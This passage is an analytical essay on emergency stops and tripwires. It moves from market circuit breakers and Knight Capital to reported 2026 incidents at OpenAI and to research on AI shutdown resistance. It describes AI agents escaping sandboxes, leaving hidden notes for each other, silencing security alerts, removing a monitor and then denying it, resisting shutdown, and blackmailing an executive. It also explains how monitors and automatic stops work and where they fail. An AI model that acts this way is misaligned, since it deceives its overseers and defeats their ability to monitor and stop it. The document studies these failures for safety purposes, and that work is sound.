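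August 24, 2015 was the first serious test of the separate halts. Share prices had been falling around the world, and *US equity market structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) describes a tumultuous opening with sudden, abnormal price moves. The regulator counted 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products (InvestmentNews, *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Trading in the affected products halted more than three times each on average, but the market-wide breaker never tripped.

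A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, nearly half of the New York Stock Exchange shares that the funds held did not start trading on time, partly because of safeguards against a sell-off. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth or easily offset the risk of buying them. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings, which triggered trading halts in those funds too.

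The pauses did not always help. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that one speaker at an SEC committee meeting said five minutes was sometimes too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds halted again almost at once. Another speaker, Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage firm, said the professional traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* reports that he thought their absence kept the halts recurring.

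The late openings were not the only cause. A large fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq-listed stock opened on schedule. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products never halted. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the funds' halts to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of people willing to take the other side. Halts in the shares probably made that shortage worse.

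The New York Stock Exchange later proposed a market-wide halt based on the number of securities that had already halted, treating those halts as a sign of trouble. A company that runs many AI agents could use a similar rule, because stopping one agent may leave others waiting for its work or acting on old data.

Exchanges still had to coordinate some halts by telephone in March 2020. The Chicago futures exchange halted trading manually after hearing of each breach on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during these delays over the four days.

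### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large American brokerage, traded for about 45 minutes because nothing stopped it automatically. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the program still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter this feature used to detect when an order was complete, and they never retested the feature.

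In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old feature. When trading opened on August 1, the eighth server began filling the same orders over and over. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also lagged during heavy trading.

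Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. If the pace had been steady, a tripwire set at the account's limit would have fired within the first second. Instead, staff tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old feature on those as well.

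The SEC also faulted Knight for fixing earlier problems too narrowly. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Test data had similarly reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. Knight corrected the trading desk's system but did not ask more broadly whether its controls could stop wrong orders. It did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

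A strict limit would not have caused a magnet effect, because the faulty program would have behaved the same way whatever the limit was. For ordinary software errors, a tripwire's designer mainly has to balance false trips against missed ones. For traders, the designer also has to consider how the threshold will change their behavior. The same is true for an AI that knows about its tripwire and might act early to avoid a shutdown.

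The comparison with traders has limits. Each trader fears being locked in while others get out first, but a single AI has no such rivals. When frightened investors sell, others with different aims may buy because the price looks low, which slows the fall. Many copies of one AI model would probably all respond to a threshold in the same way at the same time, with no one acting differently to offset them. And no ordinary trader can keep a whole index from falling, but an AI may control the behaviour that its monitor measures, so it could stay just below the threshold indefinitely.

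## OpenAI's automatic stop for training runs in 2026

Like Knight Capital in 2012, OpenAI had plenty of warnings in the summer of 2026 but no automatic stop on the programs that went wrong. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with a new monitoring system and a strict rule about when staff must pause an experiment. On September 20, the new system detected another agent getting onto the internet, but the agent kept running for more than two hours.

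### Warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers designed to keep them off the internet. They could still reach a shared server inside the company, which they used to download software packages. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for the answers elsewhere.

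OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training, agents began leaving notes for one another on the package server on May 12 and used the same server to reach the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed both in late May.

On June 27 a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

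The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before. On July 4 their traffic crashed it. Staff investigated, found the intrusion, took the server offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on July 7. A day later, agents had found another way onto the internet and were leaving notes again.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or realize why it mattered. Its own responders had found the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached the people who needed it to decide whether to restart the tests.

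Two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The employees said executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

OpenAI has conceded that it missed chances. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, points out that the company wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could" in the full technical report.

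### How long it took to notice and to stop

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

An alert from OpenAI's security tools led to the discovery on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. This was partly luck, because the alert came from a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own research systems, which were not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in their evidence, so the connection would probably have been found anyway, but perhaps later.

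OpenAI then had trouble stopping everything. It began shutting down ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked the test completely the next day. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It later found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut that down on July 29. The company is now building tools that let responders find and halt tests across the organization by type of agent or task. Such a kill switch would have been useful in July even without an automatic trigger.

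### Why the monitors were not running

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read other models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a version from March 2026 in which GPT-5.4 read the full record of each agent session and gave it a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending. Blockchain News' *OpenAI GPT-5.4 monitors AI agents misalignment* reports that this monitor covered more than 99.9 percent of traffic.

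That coverage was for coding agents that OpenAI's staff used in their own work. The company also monitored many training runs, but not the ExploitGym tests. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, the internal use and training of its most advanced models. It also ran the tests without many of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do at their best. As a result, agents that were very good at breaking into computers worked with few restrictions and no chain-of-thought monitor.

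OpenAI had shown that it could pause a model, but the pause depended on staff noticing a problem first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after noticing failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company then added monitoring of whole sessions and restored limited access.

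OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system on a case whose outcome it already knew, after using hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff received an alert, found the message board and let the test continue.

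### How the August system works

OpenAI announced its new system on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One reason was the break-in, and another was early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

Monitoring starts inside the model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes many internal numbers for each token. Small detectors check these numbers at every token for signs of trouble and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators review the agent's actions, any written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for things like data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

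OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends its highest-priority alert, called P0, which pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't "conclusively" establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

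The monitoring is mandatory whenever OpenAI trains or tests a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July break-in. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use.

OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20 percent as much computing power as the models they watch, although this varies a lot. Working in stages reduces the computing power needed. If an investigator uses as much computing power as the session it reviews, investigating every session would double the total. If detectors instead use 5 percent as much computing power as the model and pass only 15 percent of the work to investigators, monitoring adds 20 percent.

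Like any rule that requires two monitors to agree, this one reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous sessions, because the investigators never see the sessions that the detectors overlook. If the detectors catch 95 percent of dangerous sessions and the investigators recognize 95 percent of those, the system catches about 90 percent.

A model might also fool the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. The models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to deceive the programs that graded them. OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs its monitors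 read, which is encouraging because a false log could hide a problem from every stage at once.

### Pausing unless the alert is clearly false

In most companies, someone who wants to stop expensive work has to justify stopping it. That was effectively the rule on June 27, when a suspicious scan and an unauthorized message board were not enough to stop a test. Under the August rule, staff would have had to pause unless they could show that the alert was false, and they could hardly have shown that once they had seen the message board.

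This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in the first half hour. The person who wants to continue the run now has to make the case for it, whereas before, an engineer who wasn't sure had to persuade managers who were waiting for a release.

The rule can make sense even if most alerts are false. Suppose a pause costs C, an escape that it would have prevented costs H, and the chance that an alert is real is p. Pausing is the better choice whenever

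pH > C.

If only 1 percent of alerts are real, as with the single monitor in the base-rate example, a pause is worthwhile if an escape would do more than 100 times as much harm as the pause. Stopping one test for a few hours is a small delay compared with the weeks of delay that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

The rule has two obvious weaknesses. It depends on people under pressure to judge honestly what counts as conclusive, and it can take an hour, with up to 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the decision. An hour would probably have been quick enough in July, when the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers, but faster agents may not leave an hour to respond.

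OpenAI says its "end goal" is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for lesser problems. It is also working on a dead-man's switch that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time, for example because they are asleep. The August rule, by contrast, is meant for cases where staff are unsure.

### The run that did not stop on September 20

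On Sunday, September 20, OpenAI was training a model to search for information. The model had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its searches failed, it used a gap in the network restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot.

Turkish outlet DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* and Argentine outlet Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) give the times from OpenAI's incident report. The 10:32 deadline in the table follows from the August rule, which gives staff 30 minutes after being paged.

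| Time | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives a reply from the chatbot | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises a P0 alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 10:32 | The 30 minutes for ruling out danger end | 42 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

Other outlets, including TechSpot in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), say the alert came at about 15 minutes. Either way, the monitor and the reviewer both worked quickly. About 90 percent of the delay came after a person had seen the alert.

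Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it.

In August, OpenAI described a system in which staff decided whether to pause. By September 20, the system apparently also had an automatic stop, or at least people thought it did. With such a stop in place, if a run continues after a P0 alert, the stop may have failed, or the system may have classified stopping as unnecessary. Staff who trust the automation may well assume the second.

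Staff should have paused the run, because the 30-minute rule calls for a pause when in doubt, but they didn't stop it until two hours after the deadline. The failure of the automatic stop seems to have contributed to this delay, so the automatic and human safeguards were not really independent. The operators at Salem, who had a much clearer emergency, stopped their reactor by hand within about half a minute.

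OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second held in this run, but detection is of little use if nothing then stops the agent, and neither assumption covered that.

The monitor had performed less well in other cases. OpenAI searched its records and found more agents that had reached outside services in a similar way. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor had not given all of these cases the severity rating OpenAI expected. When an agent got out but failed to retrieve the information it was searching for, the monitor sometimes misclassified the incident as a failed attempt to get out. DonanımHaber adds that a separate network sensor, which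 might have caught the unusual traffic, did not cover the environment used for the September run.

The agent did little harm. After a test question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. The other four asked about ways to get further onto the web. It never found the author and told the user so. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. An agent trying to break into something could have done more harm in the same two and a half hours.

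### What OpenAI has published about false alarms

A company that fully automates its shutdowns has to accept that some will be mistakes. The number depends on how often the monitor wrongly raises its highest alert. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, offers some evidence because it describes a monitor on models that customers use. This monitor checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it takes a consequential action, such as deleting or transferring data, and can stop the conversation automatically.

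OpenAI warns developers that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. A flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. But if the monitor stops legitimate work, the developer has no general way to resume the conversation.

The monitor can also act too late, because it reviews actions while the agent keeps working. An agent may finish deleting a file before the monitor flags the deletion, and stopping the agent then doesn't restore the file. For some kinds of requests, the system can send an alert but can't stop anything automatically. An alert record that marks a request as paused confirms only that the system registered a block. OpenAI tells developers to check the task's state themselves, which would also have helped the staff on duty on September 20.

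The guide gives no rate for false alarms, so nobody outside the company can judge how much work a fully automatic shutdown would interrupt. At 100 false alarms per million sessions, as in the base-rate example, three teams that spent the full half hour on every alarm would lose 50 hours each. If every alarm stopped a whole training run, the loss could be far greater, since a single run can contain many sessions.

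This is a good reason to automate small stops before large ones. Ending one agent's session does little harm if the alarm is false, and in September it would have been enough to cut off the agent's questions. The company could then halt the whole run only when several agents are involved or the first stop fails. OpenAI's plan for "tiered responses" is consistent with this approach.

### Pauses and repairs

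People, not automatic triggers, ordered all the larger pauses after these incidents. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once that work met new security rules. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

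For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after those two weeks. OpenAI also kept a significant amount of research on Astra and hacking paused until the work could meet a tougher security standard.

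After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. It promised to keep the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more security testing. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, although the training had correctly penalized the behavior. Infobae pointed out that the pause was voluntary and would last as long as OpenAI chose.

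According to Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), this was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since it tightened security in August. There may have been another that weekend, as Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

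Most of the repairs that OpenAI has described address the route the agent used to get out. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the agent's access, and began adding detectors for the kind of traffic involved. These changes should make a repeat less likely, but they wouldn't help against an agent that found a different gap, and the automatic stop would then matter again.

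OpenAI is revising its response procedures and has begun testing the chain of alerts. The process industry would regard such tests as basic. An automatic stop that has never halted a live run deserves at least as much suspicion as an untested shutdown valve. A useful drill would start with a harmless fake escape and end only when the run had actually stopped. Some drills should disable the automatic stop without warning, so that staff get used to stopping a run themselves.

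In October OpenAI disclosed two cases where its coding agents had weakened their own monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither case received a P0 rating, the only level that pages the security team immediately, and that neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that falls short. A missing monitor would then trigger a stop, much as a dead signal line does in many chemical plants.

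## AI agents that switch off alerts or resist being shut down

The two coding agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 were doing routine work and weren't trying to break into anything. They did far less harm than the agents in the July break-in, but their interference with their safeguards is harder to explain. Researchers had already spent more than a year studying the related question of whether AI models let people shut them down.

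### Two routine jobs at OpenAI

On October 3, an OpenAI researcher asked an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' comments on Slack, a workplace chat service, into test tasks, and told it not to post anything there. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that 82 messages later, while repairing the test software, the agent applied the ban on posting to the automatic alerts sent to OpenAI's security team.

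According to Help Net Security, the agent at first concluded, correctly, that the rule did not cover safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the job agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. It told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

On October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying a feature from a reference program into a developer's code. The developer's code used a monitor that the reference program did not, so the agent removed the monitor, although another agent had told it never to disable monitoring, even temporarily. It reported that the job was done but did not mention the monitor. When the developer asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

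OpenAI disclosed both cases on October 20. It rated neither P0, and neither run stopped automatically. In the missed trip of September 20, staff at least had a P0 alert to act on. Neither case led to a break-in at an outside service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, so the lower rating is reasonable as a measure of harm. But it is a poor basis for deciding whom to alert, because a security team that has lost its alerts may not hear about the next incident, which could be worse.

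OpenAI said that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The company has suggested that the agents may just have been too persistent, which could be harmless, but The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that it is still trying to determine whether they did so because they were overzealous in following instructions or because they tend to evade monitoring.

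### When the monitor runs but nobody gets the alert

In the October 3 case, the monitor kept running and recording its findings, but no one received an alert. Anyone who checked only whether the monitor was on would have thought everything was fine. An automatic stop could still have fired if it read the monitor's records directly instead of waiting for the alert.

A company could guard against this by sending a harmless test alert along the same route every few minutes and treating a missing one as an alarm, much like a dead-man's switch. The test alert should not look like a real one, as NORAD's false warnings of June 1980 showed.

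OpenAI has also seen several cases where an agent that was itself still monitored launched new work with monitoring switched off. The company has updated the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions so that it looks specifically for attempts to disable monitoring and blocks them. This should help, but the reviewer also has to interpret instructions and could make the same kind of mistake as the agents.

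A monitor is safer where the agent can't change it. According to SMARTmania, the monitoring of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is hard to switch off because it runs outside the agent's reach, in the service that processes the model's requests. Monitoring in tests is easier to switch off because OpenAI does not require it for weaker models.

Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover all use of agents, and there were simple ways to disable it, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic left the details out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. That was sensible, since a future model could learn from them, but without them outsiders can't judge how serious the gaps are.

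### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. As Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model had to solve a list of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

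Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, GPT-5's rate fell to 0 and o3's to 2 percent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2 percent when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

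Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports almost the opposite for Grok 4, with resistance rising from 93 to 97 percent under the stricter instructions. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the experiment. Palisade varied the instruction's wording and its position, which was either in the user's message or in the background instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. If the position explains the difference, the same command could stop Grok 4 almost every time or almost never, depending on where the operator put it.

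Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that ambiguous instructions explained much of the resistance. The models had been told to finish the math problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the team changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first and to explain how to comply, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, each complied in all 500. The models also complied when the instructions said that a newer model would replace them, which is when a desire to survive should have been strongest.

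These results are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in those three models, but weaker evidence that a clear instruction always works. A model that resisted 0.3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 trials without resisting. At that rate, a company that had to stop a million sessions would meet resistance in about 3,000 of them.

Palisade replied that some models still resisted shutdown under its strictest instructions, so ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". It thinks the most likely cause is reinforcement learning that taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully. Palisade and its critics both think the unfinished math problems were a large part of the reason for the resistance, so they disagree less than the headlines about a "survival drive" suggest.

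Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions. He is right that the results are little evidence of whether an AI would resist shutdown in order to cause a catastrophe. But an emergency stop is unreliable if it works only when someone words the command carefully, because the person sending it may be frightened and in a hurry.

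### Newer models and plainer requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. They took records of agents' coding sessions, cut each one off partway and inserted a request to stop. The model under test then had to respond as if the session were its own. The seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six versions of the request and ten cutoff points made 63,000 trials. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator.

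Most models nearly always stopped. On average, the seven models failed to stop 0.8 percent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands), and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers. But some individual rates were much higher. In the developers' sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B, an openly available Chinese model, failed to stop 18.2 percent of the time when simply told to stop now.

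Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller test without the signature check. In another test, they hid fake stop requests in data that the agents read while working. The correct response was to ignore these requests and keep working.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
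| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures in the table are for Terminal-Bench 2. Without a signature check, the models that stopped most readily for their operators were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Gemini obeyed 96 percent of genuine requests but also 26 of the 32 fake ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost every fake request, but it also ignored 23 percent of genuine ones. With the check available, Fable 5 stopped every time. Much of its apparent resistance was therefore probably reasonable doubt about who was asking.

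Doubt can't explain all of the remaining cases, because the published rates imply that in roughly 300 of the 63,000 trials, an agent confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Some of these agents may have chosen the wrong response by mistake. In almost a fifth of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone the shutdown. Others tried to finish their task. Kimi K3 responded to a warning about its computing budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", although the same message included an instruction to stop immediately.

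Few agents openly refused to stop. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most agents that failed to stop just issued their next command, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

The agents may have behaved better because they recognized the test as a test. Two other AI models rated how much the transcripts looked like a test, and gave the benchmark tasks scores of about 0.95 or higher but the developers' sessions only 0.79. The agents also had only the goals in their instructions, and a misaligned AI might resist more strongly to pursue its own aims.

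An operator can also stop a program without its cooperation, for example by using the relay in the data center. Cooperation still matters because a cooperative model can shut down whatever it has launched elsewhere.

The experiment did not test whether an agent would prevent people from sending a stop request. An agent that silenced the security team's alerts, as one did on October 3, could get a perfect score because nobody would know to stop it. An agent that obeys stop requests may also exceed its limits before one arrives. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when an authorized person asked, yet it was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

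### Misunderstanding, persistence or evasion

An agent may switch off a safeguard because it has misread its instructions, because the safeguard is in the way of its task, or because it wants to avoid oversight. Clearer instructions could fix a misreading. If the agent is putting its task ahead of the safeguard, the company would need to change the training that rewards finishing at any cost. Neither change would be enough if the agent wanted to avoid oversight, because it might follow a clear rule only while it thought someone was watching.

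Misreading doesn't explain the October 3 case very well, because the agent started with the right interpretation and then dropped it. Persistence is more plausible, since the agent was trying to repair software whose monitor had stalled. The October 6 agent may have copied the reference program too literally, but that doesn't explain why it ignored an explicit warning. That agent's false denial is the best evidence of evasion in either case, but it isn't proof, because models also give wrong accounts of their work when there is nothing to hide.

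The explanations can also overlap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes unauthorized access to outside computers by the company's models partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent that reasons this way might misread a rule because the wrong reading lets it finish the job. A clearer rule would be harder to misread, but the agent might find another excuse.

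The blackmail in Anthropic's experiment is harder to explain by persistence. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive in a version where they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have had the same aims. Anthropic suspected the cause was a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup.

OpenAI plans three kinds of tests to find out whether its agents tend to evade monitoring specifically. One kind uses pairs of nearly identical tasks, such as copying code from a reference program that lacks a safety monitor, and then from one that lacks an equally inconvenient tool for measuring speed. If the agent removes both equally often, it is probably copying too literally or clearing obstacles. If it removes the safety monitor much more often, that points to evasion.

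Such a comparison needs many trials because the behavior is rare. Suppose an agent removes the safety monitor in 3 percent of runs and the speed tool in 1 percent. In 100 runs of each task, OpenAI would expect the agent to remove the monitor three times and the speed tool once, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 runs of each, it would expect 30 removals and 10, a difference about three times as large as chance would typically produce.

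OpenAI will also restart agents repeatedly from the same point to see how they continue. If the October 3 agent usually left the alerts on, its decision to silence them may have been due to chance. Researchers could then add a sentence saying that the ban on messages does not cover safety alerts. If the agent stopped silencing them, that would suggest it had misread the ban. If it silenced them only when the monitor was holding up its work, that would suggest persistence. If it silenced them even when the rule was clear and the monitor was not hindering its work, evasion would be the most likely explanation.

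The third method is to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it represents the monitor as something to avoid. This could be especially useful because a model that would evade oversight has an incentive to behave well in tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI admitted in its safety documentation for Astra that it "would likely be unable to catch" the model if it covertly underperformed. OpenAI would therefore learn more from a test in which Astra misbehaves than from one in which it behaves well.

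The same problem affects OpenAI's evidence that Astra is an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That probably reflects some real progress, but a model that hid its misbehavior better would also draw fewer flags. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI acknowledged when it launched Astra that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

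Persistence is the best-supported explanation so far, because it fits Palisade's results, many of the reasons that agents gave Biyani and colleagues, and at least the first of OpenAI's October cases. A persistent agent can do as much damage to a safeguard as one that intends to escape. OpenAI could therefore give its highest rating to any unauthorized change to a monitor or its alerts, without waiting to find out why the agent made it.

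## AI chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed

An agent that can switch off a software monitor would find it harder to change the chip it runs on. Researchers have proposed AI chips that need a valid, signed licence to run and stop if nobody renews it.

Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed are the closest AI design to a dead-man's switch, and Petrie (2025) calls them that in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, offline and shielded by its owner.

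### An idea from export control

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. Its main aim was to enforce export controls on AI chips, which smugglers were already evading. Where the rules required it, the module would stop the chip from working unless it had an up-to-date "operating licence" from the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if the owner had acquired the chip illegally or would not take part in a legally required check.

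The same switch could serve AI safety. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, said in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) that a developer might be able to deploy a model only after it had passed a safety evaluation. By September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* had described the chip as the "proposed ultimate kill switch".

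Later designs differ mostly in how hard they would be to defeat. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed putting the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, seemed to have the necessary security features, so an update might have added licensing to chips that customers already owned. Petrie guessed that a first version would take three months to develop.

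*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the AI chip itself. Each block controls a small but essential operation that will not run without a licence.

The hardware versions are still a long way from production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives such mechanisms its lowest readiness rating, which means that no functional prototype exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by another 4 years before enough chips are in use.

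### What the chip checks

Most of the designs rely on digital signatures. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, a secret number. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. An owner who takes the chip apart therefore finds nothing that would help them forge a licence.

In Petrie's firmware design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

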